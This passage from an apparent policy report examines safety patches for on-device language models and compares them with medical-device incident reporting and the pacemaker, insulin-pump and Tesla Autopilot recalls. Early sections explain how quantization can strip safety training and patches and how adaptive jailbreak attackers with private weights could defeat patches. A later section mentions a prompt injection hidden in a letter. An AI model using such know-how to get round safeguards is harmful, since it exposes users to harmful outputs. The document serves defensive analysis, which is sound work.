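The main difficulty is size. Li and colleagues judged many of their answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 4 GB, as much as Chrome's entire on-device model. The safety models that Simon found in macOS are far smaller, and filters of that size will presumably miss more, especially when the harm depends on context.

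A filter might block a false answer, such as Gemma's allegation about a senator, but it can't replace it with a true one. RSAC's attack on Apple's model got past the filters and the model's own safeguards, so a provider may need to repair both.

### Why each compressed version needs its own tests

A patch that works in the laboratory may have to work on a different version of the model on the device, because phones and laptops usually run compressed versions. With 4-bit quantization, each weight in a group can take only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.31 is rounded to 0.3. This rounding leaves most answers intact, but it can disrupt refusals more easily.

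*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) summarizes several findings from that year. Kharinaev and colleagues found that quantization can remove safety training while perplexity stays low, so the model still writes well. Zhang and colleagues found that quantized models could recover up to 83 percent of the sensitive information they had been trained to forget. This is a problem for developers who try to remove dangerous knowledge before publishing weights, since many people run quantized copies.

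Stronger compression can also bring back bias. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that models compressed to 3 bits gave biased answers on 6 to 21 percent of the test items they had previously answered without bias. Standard measures of quality did not reveal the change.

*Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can strengthen a model's refusals as well as weaken them, and that 4-bit versions sometimes preserve or even improve trustworthiness. A provider therefore can't assume that a quantized model is slightly worse than the original and allow for that loss.

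Even two devices with identical weights can behave differently, because software can also save memory by compressing the KV cache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations for the earlier part of a conversation. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights. Safety collapsed at 6 bits for a Qwen model but only at 2 bits for a Gemma model, and measuring perplexity again did not reveal the problem. No single setting was safe for every model. According to the paper, filters may not reliably make up for the loss.

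Pruning compresses a model by removing weights that seem unimportant. There is less evidence on how pruning affects safety, and that evidence is also mixed. Han and Takahashi cite a 2024 study that found safety training brittle under pruning, and a later method, Antidote, that prunes a model to restore its safety after harmful fine-tuning.

Compression can weaken the patch itself. Suppose a patch raises a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the provider then rounds it to the nearest 0.1. Both values round to 0.3, so the patch has no effect on that weight. Keeping the adapter separate at 16 bits avoids this problem but slows the model down. A learned prefix also avoids it, and the refusal tests by Arif and colleagues show that a prefix can work on 4-bit models.

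A provider should therefore test the exact files and settings that it ships. If it offers two model sizes, each at two levels of compression and with three adapters, it has 12 combinations to test for every patch. It can automate most of this testing, but the testing still makes a small patch much more complicated than its download size suggests.

### Attackers who adapt and owners who decline

None of the three patch studies shows that a patch holds against an attacker who studies it and adapts. Arif and colleagues come closest, because one of their jailbreak methods, PAIR, uses another language model to rewrite a prompt after each failed attempt. However, they allowed PAIR only five attempts per request and used a simplified version of another attack. Someone with a private copy of the model has no limit on attempts, and can use the weights and the patch to calculate which changes to a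 prompt weaken refusals most.

Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their study, partly because customers of a hosted service can't see the weights. Han and Takahashi tested only fixed prompts. A convincing test for on-device models would measure how often skilled attackers succeed when they have the patched model, the patch file and several weeks.

The studies also don't measure whether people with full control of the weights would install a patch. Someone who wants harmful answers will decline, but a school or small company that runs a downloaded model would probably welcome a free patch. If runtime programs such as Ollama warned owners about withdrawn models, they could offer patches in the same way, and the programs' developers could publish how many owners accept.

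Vendor-updated models largely avoid this problem. Chrome already checks for new adapters every day, and a device can verify a patch's digital signature before installing it. A small patch could be a practical stopgap while the provider prepares new weights, if it passes the same tests.

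## Medical AI devices: how incidents are reported and where reports go missing

A provider can only patch a flaw it knows about. Makers of medical devices have had a legal duty to report failures for decades, and that duty now covers more than a thousand AI products on the US market (*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*). Medicine is therefore a good place to see how incident reporting works for AI. So far it works rather badly, and some of the reasons would apply equally to a language model on a phone.

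### How one failure becomes a public record

In January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow Analysis, which uses a CT scan to estimate whether narrowed arteries restrict blood flow to the heart. The result was negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain, and another scan showed the first result was wrong. Doctors urgently sent the patient for cardiac catheterization. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the case in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*.

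US law requires manufacturers and importers of medical devices, and facilities that use them, such as hospitals, to report certain events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A manufacturer must report a death or serious injury that its device may have caused or contributed to. It must also report a malfunction that would probably cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was harmed this time. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report after learning of the event, but only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

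HeartFlow reported the false negative as an injury, and the report went into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). FDA staff search such reports for clusters that might point to an unknown risk, and the agency can then press the maker for a correction or a recall. HeartFlow investigated and found that one of its analysts had made a mistake, so the software needed no repair. The database still lists the event as an injury, and anyone who counts injuries without reading the descriptions will blame the software for it.

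FDA is replacing MAUDE with the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). It launched AEMS in March 2026 to replace seven databases that together received about 6 million reports a year, and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a guide for device makers from early June, describes MAUDE as already replaced, but FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* still describes the consolidation as under way.

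AEMS publishes reports in real time and should make them easier to search. According to Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), AEMS covers device reports back to 1986, while MAUDE offered only the last decade. The firm also notes that manufacturers' reporting duties stay the same, so a report that would have lacked important facts in MAUDE will still lack them in AEMS.

One of the most useful facts in a report is exactly which product failed. Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code whose first part identifies the maker and model. The second part can give the lot, serial number or expiry date, and for downloaded software it gives the version number. If 30 hospitals report wrong readings and every report has the same version number, the maker knows which version to investigate and whom to warn.

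### A few products account for most reports

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices that FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 to 943 reports in MAUDE. The reports are very concentrated. Of the 20 product types in their table, the top two account for 63 percent of the reports, and the top four account for 776 reports, or 82 percent. The table doesn't support their claim that fewer than five devices account for over 98 percent of the reports, compared with about 85 percent for devices without AI, because four devices can't account for more reports than the four largest product types.

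The first, with 319 reports, is a laboratory system from bioMérieux that identifies microbes. Most of the reports concern misidentified microbes, and many of those errors seem to come from gaps in the system's library of known profiles. The second, with 275 reports, is a blood glucose meter that DarioHealth sells directly to consumers along with a phone app.

These figures don't show that either product is unusually dangerous. Both may have many users, or makers who are unusually careful about reporting. A product with few reports can still be dangerous. A platform that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could kill someone the next time.

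Most AI medical devices have no reports in the FDA's MAUDE database. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched MAUDE for 903 devices by name and found reports for 52, just under 6 percent. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives a similar figure of 5.2 percent. Some devices without reports probably work well, while others may have few users or users who don't report problems, and these cases look the same in the database.

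The reports that are filed are often incomplete. In Babic and colleagues' sample, 32 percent of reports lacked the date of the event, compared with 22 percent for medical devices in general. None gave the location, which is also missing from 90 percent of all device reports. Location matters more for AI, because a model that works well in one hospital can do worse in another with different patients or equipment.

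Even the most serious classification, death, is unreliable. Two of the 943 reports were classified as deaths, both involving Dario users. In one, the company recorded that the death was unrelated to the meter, and in the other, the user's husband gave no indication that the meter had played a part.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates FDA's regime for AI devices as strong on accountability, partly because of MAUDE and partly because FDA can order recalls and withdraw authorization. Those powers are a good reason for the rating, but MAUDE looks like a much weaker one, given how little most of its reports contain.

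### Early recalls and missing clinical tests

FDA clears nearly all AI devices through a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker doesn't have to test it on patients first. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 percent). About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices as a whole. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the 182 events.

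Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for the type of company, the medical specialty and whether FDA had cleared the device before 2020. This doesn't prove that testing prevents recalls. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which may be partly because large companies sell more units and have better systems for noticing faults. The study left out software updates that makers hadn't labeled as recalls, so it probably missed many corrections. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

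Ren and colleagues studied a largely overlapping set of devices and found a similar difference in the raw figures. Makers had recalled 7.8 percent of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. But the difference shrank in a statistical model that accounted for other characteristics. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated risk of a recall in the first year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Part of the explanation may be that makers recalled 12 percent of products that combine software with hardware, but 2 percent of software-only products.

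They also found, more importantly for on-device models, that 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice in Europe. The search by name may have missed some. Still, makers often seem to learn of serious faults in other ways, such as through their own tests or complaints that never reach a public database. Similarly, outside researchers rather than users found the flaw in Apple's model.

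### Failures that no single patient reveals

The FDA's reporting rules date from 1995, when the typical device was hardware. When a pump breaks or a hip implant cracks, the failure happens in one patient at one time, and somebody can usually see it. An AI device can be badly wrong on average without making a clear mistake in any one case.

Babic and colleagues give an example in which a device estimates that a patient has an 80 percent chance of a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. This can't be called a malfunction, because the estimate left a 20 percent chance that the patient was healthy. But if the device gives the same estimate to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty. To notice this, somebody has to collect all 100 results and compare them with the final diagnoses, and a form about one patient doesn't include that information.

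Gradual changes cause similar problems. The patients may change, as when a device developed on younger men is used by older ones (covariate shift), or the relationship between the inputs and the right answer may change (concept drift). In either case, accuracy can fall slowly even though nothing in the device has broken, so a person filling in a report has no good answer for the date of the event.

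The number of reports could also fall because a product is so bad that staff stop using it. Doctors who find that a triage program gives poor advice will probably ignore it, and few would think of the poor advice as a malfunction to report.

Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA a report for every quarter in which the training data or hospitals' use of the device changes significantly. Makers would also compare pairs of similar patients to check that the device gives them similar results. A language model provider could run the same kind of check by giving its model the same medical question under different names or in different dialects.

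European rules go a little further than American ones. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to report serious incidents, and Article 88 also requires them to report a statistically significant increase in incidents that are not serious individually. This could catch some failures that American forms miss, if the maker hears about the minor incidents and knows roughly how often people use the product.

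European makers must also publish field safety notices, which tell users about a problem and what the maker is doing about it. Ren and colleagues collected these notices from the websites of regulators in 18 countries, including Switzerland and the UK. After removing duplicates and irrelevant notices, they had 179 for the AI devices in their study. Twenty-five devices had notices in Europe but no reports in MAUDE, the American database, and makers had recalled seven of those devices in the United States.

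### Getting future changes approved in advance

Until recently, a maker that wanted to retrain a medical AI model usually had to ask the regulator to approve it again. This rule was meant to keep untested changes away from patients, but approval was slow and expensive, so makers seldom retrained their models and old ones stayed in use. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding that only 2 percent of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data.

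A predetermined change control plan offers a way around this. When the maker first applies for authorization, it describes the changes it expects to make, the method it will use, and the tests each new version must pass. If FDA accepts the plan, any version that follows it needs no further review before release. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress expressly authorized them. FDA issued final guidance on them in December 2024.

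A plan can cover retraining, supporting new scanners, or adding a group of patients, but not a new purpose or a change that brings new kinds of risk. González and colleagues add that the maker should decide in advance what to do if a new version is better for some patients and worse for others. The maker should also keep records that let it reproduce any result from the original input and the version that was running.

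### A plan for an offline clinical language model

Suppose a company sells rural clinics a laptop with a language model that works without the internet. The model summarizes referral letters for nurses and lists each patient's medicines and allergies. The company built it on an open-weight model, so the weights change only when the company changes them. Its plan might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What the company commits to |
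|---|---|
| Permitted changes | Retraining or new adapters for new drug names and letter formats; updated filters |
| Changes that need a new review | Recommending treatment; writing for patients instead of nurses |
| Test before release | At most 4 missed allergies in 1,000 letters that mention one, using the compressed model that clinics will run |
| Delivery | Download or USB drive, with the previous version kept on the laptop |
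| Monitoring | Nurses check 50 such letters a month; the clinic sends only counts and the version number |
| Trigger | If clinics together find more than 20 missed allergies in 1,000 checked letters, the company tells them to stop using that version |

The limit is four because a model that really missed 1 percent of allergies would miss about 10 in 1,000 letters, and would have only a 3 percent chance of missing four or fewer. A version that passes therefore very probably has an error rate below 1 percent. Smaller groups need a stricter limit. With only 300 letters about children, the model would have to miss none for the company to be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent. The company also needs fresh letters from time to time, because a model that it has adjusted repeatedly to pass one test may do worse on everything else.

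The monitoring works only if clinics combine their results. Suppose a change in how hospitals write their letters raises the error rate to 5 percent. One clinic checking 50 letters a month would find two or three missed allergies on average, and two or fewer in more than half of months. A nurse could easily mistake this for chance. Twenty clinics would together check 1,000 letters a month and find about 50 missed allergies, far above the trigger. At an error rate of 1 percent, they would almost never find more than 20.

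Software can count some failures automatically, and clinics don't have to be online to report their counts. A nurse could read them out over the phone or hand over a USB drive when the next version arrives. But if one clinic sends its counts every month and another sends them twice a year, the company will learn about the second clinic's problems months late.

The plan has two other limits. It lets the company release a correction quickly but doesn't require clinics to install it, and it won't cover the repairs that some flaws need. If someone discovers that hidden instructions in a letter can make the model invent a prescription, the company could use the plan to send out a better filter. But if the only good repair is to redesign the product, the company needs a new review. Until that review is finished, the company should tell nurses to check every medicine against the original letter.

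To keep these promises, the company also needs to control its own model. It could not keep them with Chrome's built-in model, which Google can replace without the company knowing. With Apple's model, the company could at least stop its app from running on system versions it hadn't tested.

### FDA's policy on generative AI in 2026

The FDA has not yet settled how it will regulate medical devices that generate text. Rost notes that the agency had not authorized any generative AI device. In September 2025, according to Crowell & Moring, it asked the public how to measure the real-world performance of AI devices. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no rules.

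Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale if the maker monitors the device closely afterward, because nobody can test every question that people might put to a language model. FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring: repeating standard tests at intervals, having clinicians review a sample of the model's answers, and watching for a decline in performance. It also asks who should do this work, which hospitals and professional societies could share with the maker.

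Some of these methods suit an offline device much better than others. The maker can repeat standard tests on its own copy of the model without contacting anybody's device, and can add new attacks and new medical knowledge each time. The tests wouldn't reveal that clinics had started using the model for something else. Reviewing a sample of answers would, but somebody has to read patients' records, which is reasonable for clinic staff and much less so for a company that makes phones.

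Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is skeptical about the trade. FDA has said that data collected after release could make up for some uncertainty about a device, but in Lenz's experience the agency has been reluctant to act on this. Lenz also thinks that some monitoring ideas may require new legal powers. Another reason for caution is that the trade makes sense only if monitoring finds failures, and MAUDE's record suggests that ordinary incident reports would miss many of them. The trade would also be unwise for a product whose maker can't withdraw it.

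The paper also covers models that device makers get from other companies. FDA would evaluate the finished device rather than the underlying model alone, and it asks how device makers should detect changes that the developer makes to the model. It suggests that developers could voluntarily give FDA confidential information about a model, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. Storing a copy of an open-weight model in the device avoids unexpected changes, but the device maker then has to learn of newly discovered flaws and fix them itself.

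The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports that FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, writes that the agency's priorities for the 12 months from October 2026 include publishing draft guidance on generative AI and finalizing its January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices after release. So as of December 2026, the maker of an offline clinical model can use a change control plan but still doesn't know what monitoring FDA will expect.

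### Who would report a phone's mistakes

A general-purpose model on a phone normally falls outside all of these rules, because a product counts as a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose. If such a model gives someone a dangerous answer about a drug dose, that person has no form for reporting it, and device law does not require the provider to pass on the complaint.

An obvious objection to extending the medical system to these models is that phone users have neither the training of hospital staff nor a hospital's legal duty to report deaths and serious injuries, and most have never heard of incident reporting.

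The Dario glucose meter is a partial counterexample to this objection. People use it at home, yet it accounts for 29 percent of the reports that Babic and colleagues studied. Its users could call the company, and the company had to pass on what they told it. So a duty on the maker may be enough to get reports from ordinary consumers. But the objection does hold for the quality of those reports. In one case the company wrote that "the user refused to troubleshoot with Dario's representatives", and in another the user never answered its messages. Several users had made mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

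Somebody with a glucose meter can catch a wrong reading by repeating the test or noticing that they feel ill, but a person who asks a language model a question because they don't know the answer often can't tell that the answer is wrong, so they don't report it. Someone who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon won't report that the safeguards failed, so researchers and the provider's own testers have to find those failures.

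For vendor-updated models, a button for reporting an answer would help if the provider had to read the reports and publish a summary. The user could choose whether to attach the conversation. A seldom-connected model in a clinic or factory is closer to the medical case, because the organization running it can train staff and keep reports until the next connection. Someone with a user-held copy may not deal with any company, so a public database open to anyone would probably work better.

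### What a useful report would contain

Device law covers deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could lead to either. Text usually causes harm through what somebody does after reading it, so causation is hard to establish. If a person dies by suicide after months of conversations with a model, investigators may never agree on how much the model contributed. An incident report should therefore record what the model wrote separately from what happened next. A model that tells a parent to give a toddler four times the safe dose of a painkiller has failed even if the parent catches the error by checking the bottle. Under the American rule on malfunctions, reporting already depends on what would happen if the same failure occurred again.

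The form's categories would have to be broader than in medicine. The false allegation that Gemma generated about a senator was serious, though it caused no physical injury. A refusal can also be harmful, for instance when someone with no phone signal asks how to treat a burn and the model won't explain. If the form counted only dangerous answers, providers could improve their figures by making models refuse more often.

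The number of reports also means little without a measure of how much people use the product. Suppose one version of a model has 40 reports from 80 million requests and another has 10 from 5 million. The second has fewer reports but four times the rate, at 2 per million requests compared with 0.5. MAUDE has no usage figures, and providers of on-device models often don't have them either. Google can estimate how many phones have Gemini Nano, but a phone that uses it once a month counts the same as one that uses it every minute. Download counts for open-weight models are an even poorer guide to usage.

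Finally, the report has to show which version was running. A name like "Gemini Nano" or "Gemma" is too general, because the research on patches and compression shows that the same base model can behave differently with another adapter, filter, quantization level or memory setting. A useful identifier would cover all of these. The software should save it when the model answers. If it looked up the version only when the user complained a week later, Chrome might already have replaced the model, and the provider would investigate the wrong one.

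Users shouldn't have to find or type any of this. Chrome could add its model's version number to a report automatically, and Ollama could add the model file's identifier. For a standard file from a well-known developer, this would let investigators run exactly the same model. If the owner has retrained the model, the identifier won't match anyone else's file, and investigators will need the owner's file to reproduce the failure.

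## Pacemakers, insulin pumps and cars: recalls of products already in use

When an incident report or an outside researcher reveals a serious flaw, the company has to deal with every copy that people already own. Makers of pacemakers, insulin pumps and cars have all had to do this with software. Their recalls differed mainly in how the fix reached the product. A clinic had to install the pacemaker fix, the insulin pumps couldn't be updated, and the cars received their fix over the air. The car update may not have solved the problem, even though it reached every vehicle.

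### What counts as a recall

In American regulation, a recall can mean returning a product or repairing it without taking it from its owner. Medtronic's *URGENT* (2023), a letter to people with recalled insulin pumps, explains that a recalled medical device sometimes only needs checking, adjusting or fixing. The FDA called a 2017 pacemaker update "a recall, specifically a corrective action", in a notice that iData Research's *Firmware Update to Address Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities* reproduces.

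Companies normally start medical device recalls themselves, and the FDA then assigns each recall a class. Class I means there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause serious harm or death. Class II means it may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that serious harm is possible but unlikely. Class III means it probably won't harm anyone.

A recall's class reflects both how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The recall of Medtronic's insulin pumps was rated Class II even though someone who took control of a pump could kill the person wearing it. An attacker needed special skills and equipment and had to be nearby, which presumably made serious harm seem unlikely.

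FDA's classification of a recall can also arrive late. Medtronic began its recall on 27 June 2019, but FDA posted its record for one of the models nine months later (*Class 2 Device Recall Medtronic MiniMed Paradigm Model MMT523 Insulin Pump*, 2020), long after patients had to decide what to do.

A scale this coarse might suit language models better than a precise severity score. A flaw that makes a model tell anyone who asks the lethal dose of a common medicine would belong in the top class, while one that takes skill to exploit and only makes the model rude would belong in the lowest. People would argue about the cases in between, but a school with 500 laptops could at least tell which updates to install the same day.

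Car recalls are not sorted into classes by severity, as medical device recalls are. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates US car safety, requires the maker to describe the defect and the remedy, notify owners, and report every quarter how many cars it has fixed. The recall form also has a field for urgent advice to owners, such as to park the car outside or not to drive it. Apple gave users of its on-device model no such advice during the 160 days before its fix.

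### A pacemaker update with risks of its own

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, published a report on security flaws in devices from St. Jude Medical. St. Jude disputed the report and sued for defamation, according to The Washington Times (2017). Abbott completed its purchase of St. Jude in January 2017, and in late August it recalled about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States to install new firmware, the software embedded in a device's hardware. *Abbott Recalls 465,000 Pacemakers for Cybersecurity Patch* (Mezher, 2017) lists six affected models.

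The FDA warned that an attacker could drain a pacemaker's battery or make the device pace the heart incorrectly. No patients were known to have been harmed this way. The update took about three minutes, but patients had to visit a health care provider to get it (American Hospital Association, 2017). During the update, the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that kept its essential features working (Fortune, 2017).

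FDA asked doctors to discuss the update's benefits and risks with patients at the next regular visit and to decide whether it was right for each person. Doctors were to consider how much the patient depended on the pacemaker, how old the device was, and what the patient wanted (Fornell, 2017). FDA and Abbott advised against removing pacemakers as a precaution.

This caution makes sense because an update can go wrong. Call the chance that the update seriously harms a patient *u*, the yearly chance that an attacker does so through the flaw *a*, and the number of years the pacemaker will stay in use *L*. If the update blocks the attack completely, it lowers the patient's total risk when

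*u* < *a* · *L*.

Suppose, for illustration, that the update seriously harms 1 patient in 20,000. If all 465,000 patients had it, about 23 would be seriously harmed. For someone whose pacemaker has five years left, the update is worthwhile if the yearly risk of an attack is above 1 in 100,000. For someone who will get a new pacemaker in a year anyway, the yearly risk would have to be five times as high. A patient whose heart barely beats without the device has a larger *u*, because a failed update would be more dangerous.

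The weak point in this calculation is *a*, the yearly risk, which nobody knew and which could change suddenly. With no known attacks, it may have been close to zero in 2017, but if somebody had published a working attack tool, it could have jumped at once for every patient with an unpatched device. Waiting for the next regular visit was a bet that this wouldn't happen within a few months. It was probably a good bet, and it saved a great many special trips to the clinic.

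For a language model on a phone, the same comparison usually favors updating quickly. A bad update might make the model useless for a day, but it is unlikely to hurt the phone's owner, and an attacker can reach the model through any website or message it reads. The risks are more evenly balanced for an offline model that nurses rely on to list a patient's allergies. A clinic would be wise to update that model at a quiet time and keep the old version ready as a backup.

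Installing updates one at a time in clinics also limited the harm a bad update could have done. If the firmware had failed badly in the first few patients, a doctor would have been in the room, and Abbott could have stopped the rollout before most patients received it. Faults in a language model are harder to see, so an automatic update could spread a fault to millions of phones before anyone complained.

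### Insulin pumps that Medtronic could not patch

In June 2019 FDA warned about a flaw in older MiniMed insulin pumps, which communicate by radio with devices such as glucose meters. FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) explains that someone nearby could connect to a pump and change its settings. Too much insulin can cause dangerously low blood sugar, and too little can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, which is also dangerous. FDA knew of no patients harmed by the flaw.

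Medtronic could not adequately update these pumps, so the FDA recommended that patients replace them, and Medtronic offered alternatives. The FDA advised patients waiting for a new pump to keep the old one under their control, keep its serial number private, watch their blood sugar closely, and cancel any dose they hadn't started themselves.

Finding the patients was difficult. The American College of Physicians' *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019) reported that about 4,000 people in the United States might be affected. But Medtronic was still asking its distributors to help identify more users, according to Healio (2019), and FDA's record for just one of the models lists 23,221 units distributed. That larger figure counts pumps rather than current users. Many of those pumps were probably out of use by 2019, and some may have passed to new owners. A count of units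 sold is a poor guide to who still uses the product, and download counts for open-weight models have the same problem.

In January 2023, three and a half years after the first notice, Medtronic wrote to customers again to make sure everyone still using a pump knew about the flaw. It asked them to sign and return a confirmation form even if they had replied in 2019. The FDA's record still listed the recall as open in August 2026, more than seven years after it began.

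The second letter also departed from FDA's 2019 recommendation to replace the pumps. Medtronic now told customers that this issue didn't require them to replace their pumps, as long as they took precautions. This may be because it had received no confirmed reports of an attack. A patient who had kept both documents could reasonably wonder which to follow.

Some patients first had to work out whether the recall applied to them. For two of the models sold in the United States, it covered only software version 2.4A or lower. To find the version, users had to open the pump's status screen and scroll with the arrow keys. A program that runs language models can check the version itself, so there is little reason to make users look it up.

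### Owners who wanted the flaw

Some people with diabetes sought out these old pumps because of the flaw, which let other devices send the pumps radio commands. A user could connect a pump to a glucose sensor and a home-built program that adjusted the insulin every few minutes, even during sleep. Two do-it-yourself systems, OpenAPS and Loop, worked with old Medtronic pumps. A pump with the flaw fixed was less useful to these people.

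Medtronic's 2023 letter told customers not to connect outside devices to the pump or use software that Medtronic hadn't authorized. Anyone running a do-it-yourself system had to give it up or ignore the letter. Ignoring it could be reasonable, because the system helped every night, while an attack required a skilled stranger nearby with special equipment. But a mistake in a home-built program could also deliver the wrong dose, and no company was responsible for testing it.

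In 2019 Medtronic pointed American patients to its MiniMed 670G, which, according to RAPS, had become the first automated insulin delivery device for type 1 diabetes in 2016. The 670G probably satisfied users who mainly wanted automation, but not those who wanted to choose how the automation worked.

People who keep an older or altered language model can have similar motives. The new version may refuse to write a convincing murderer for a novelist or explain an exploit to a security tester. The update removes something they use every day, in order to prevent a harm they don't expect to cause.

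But the pump's owner mostly risks their own health, while a model without safeguards can help its owner hurt someone else, so the case for leaving users alone is much stronger for pumps. This difference doesn't settle every case involving models, because many people who dislike refusals don't want to harm anyone, and a provider that can't see how they use the model can't tell them apart from those who do.

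Providers can at least avoid giving harmless users a reason to decline updates. If one download both fixes a prompt injection flaw and adds stricter rules for fiction, a novelist may skip it and remain open to attack. Shipping the two changes separately would let the novelist install the security fix without the fiction rules.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines automatic steering with cruise control that responds to traffic, and the driver has to supervise it constantly. NHTSA investigated crashes involving the system and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable driver misuse seemed to play a part (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled all of its roughly 2.03 million US cars with Autopilot because the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

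This defect resembles a failure of a language model's safety behavior more than the flaws in the pacemakers and pumps do, because Tesla had to discourage people from using a working product dangerously. No part had broken, and no hacker was involved. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes the five parts of the remedy.

| Problem | Tesla's change |
|---|---|
| Drivers lose track of what Autopilot is doing | An optional setting that starts both functions with one pull of a lever and stops both if the driver accidentally overrides the steering |
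| Drivers use Autopilot away from highways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls there |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot starts | Closer monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutoffs |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen (Model 3 and Model Y only) |

Tesla sent the software over the air, and most cars got it quickly. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 89.7 percent of the cars had the remedy by the first quarterly report, from May 2024, and 98.8 percent by the eighth, from January 2026. Repairs were slower when Tesla recalled 487 cars with airbags that might tear, a fault that presumably needs a mechanic. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026) shows that 25 percent of those cars had been fixed by the first report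 and 75 percent by the sixth.

The remaining Autopilot cars took much longer. Between the first and second reports, the number without the remedy fell by almost half, from about 209,000 to 114,000. It fell to about 38,000 by January 2025 and almost 24,000 a year later. At that last year's pace, the number halves about every 18 months. As with iPhones, most owners update fairly soon, and a small group hardly ever does. But some of the cars still listed without the remedy probably no longer exist. Tesla reported none as scrapped, stolen or exported, which is hard to believe for two million cars going back to 2012.

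### Did the Autopilot remedy work?

On 25 April 2024, little more than four months after the recall, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened an inquiry into the remedy. It had found 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. In nine, the car hit something or someone ahead, and in six it went out of control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering, which turned off automatic steering but left cruise control on.

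The first part of the remedy addresses this last kind of crash, but Tesla left it off by default in cars already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu to turn it on, and they could turn it off again. NHTSA's testers could turn it off even while driving. In Tesla's defense, suddenly changing how a familiar control works could confuse drivers too. But it is misleading to count a car as fixed just because the safer setting is available. The same would be true of a phone whose new filter is installed but switched off by default.

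NHTSA also tested the warnings with the driver-monitoring camera covered and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that the recall had done little to solve Autopilot's problems and that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

The 20 crashes don't prove Koopman right, because nobody can tell whether crashes had become rarer without knowing how far people drove with Autopilot on. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla for the miles driven with Autopilot each week, separately for cars with and without the remedy, and for monthly mileage since January 2021. It also asked when each car received and installed the update, and how many drivers had the optional setting turned on.

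Even with these figures, it is hard to compare crash rates between cars with and without an update. Once nine cars in ten have the update, the rest are an unusual group. Their owners may drive less or rarely connect to the internet, so a difference in crash rates might have nothing to do with the software. Comparing the same cars before and after the update would reduce this problem, though weather and traffic also change over time.

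A provider can check part of a language model fix more easily, by running the same prompts through the old and new versions. Laboratory tests aren't enough for a change like Tesla's warnings. If a provider adds a notice telling people to check medical answers with a doctor, it also needs to find out whether they do.

NHTSA also noticed that, after the recall, Tesla had changed the sensitivity of the closer monitoring. A later update can weaken a software fix, so checking the fix once is not enough.

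In August 2024 NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer some of the agency's questions (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for RQ24009-01*, 2024). Tesla had put the remedy in most cars within a few months, but the investigation was apparently still open more than a year after the extension. When NHTSA began a separate investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software in October 2025, CBT News listed Autopilot among the systems already under investigation.

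### When every vehicle has the fix

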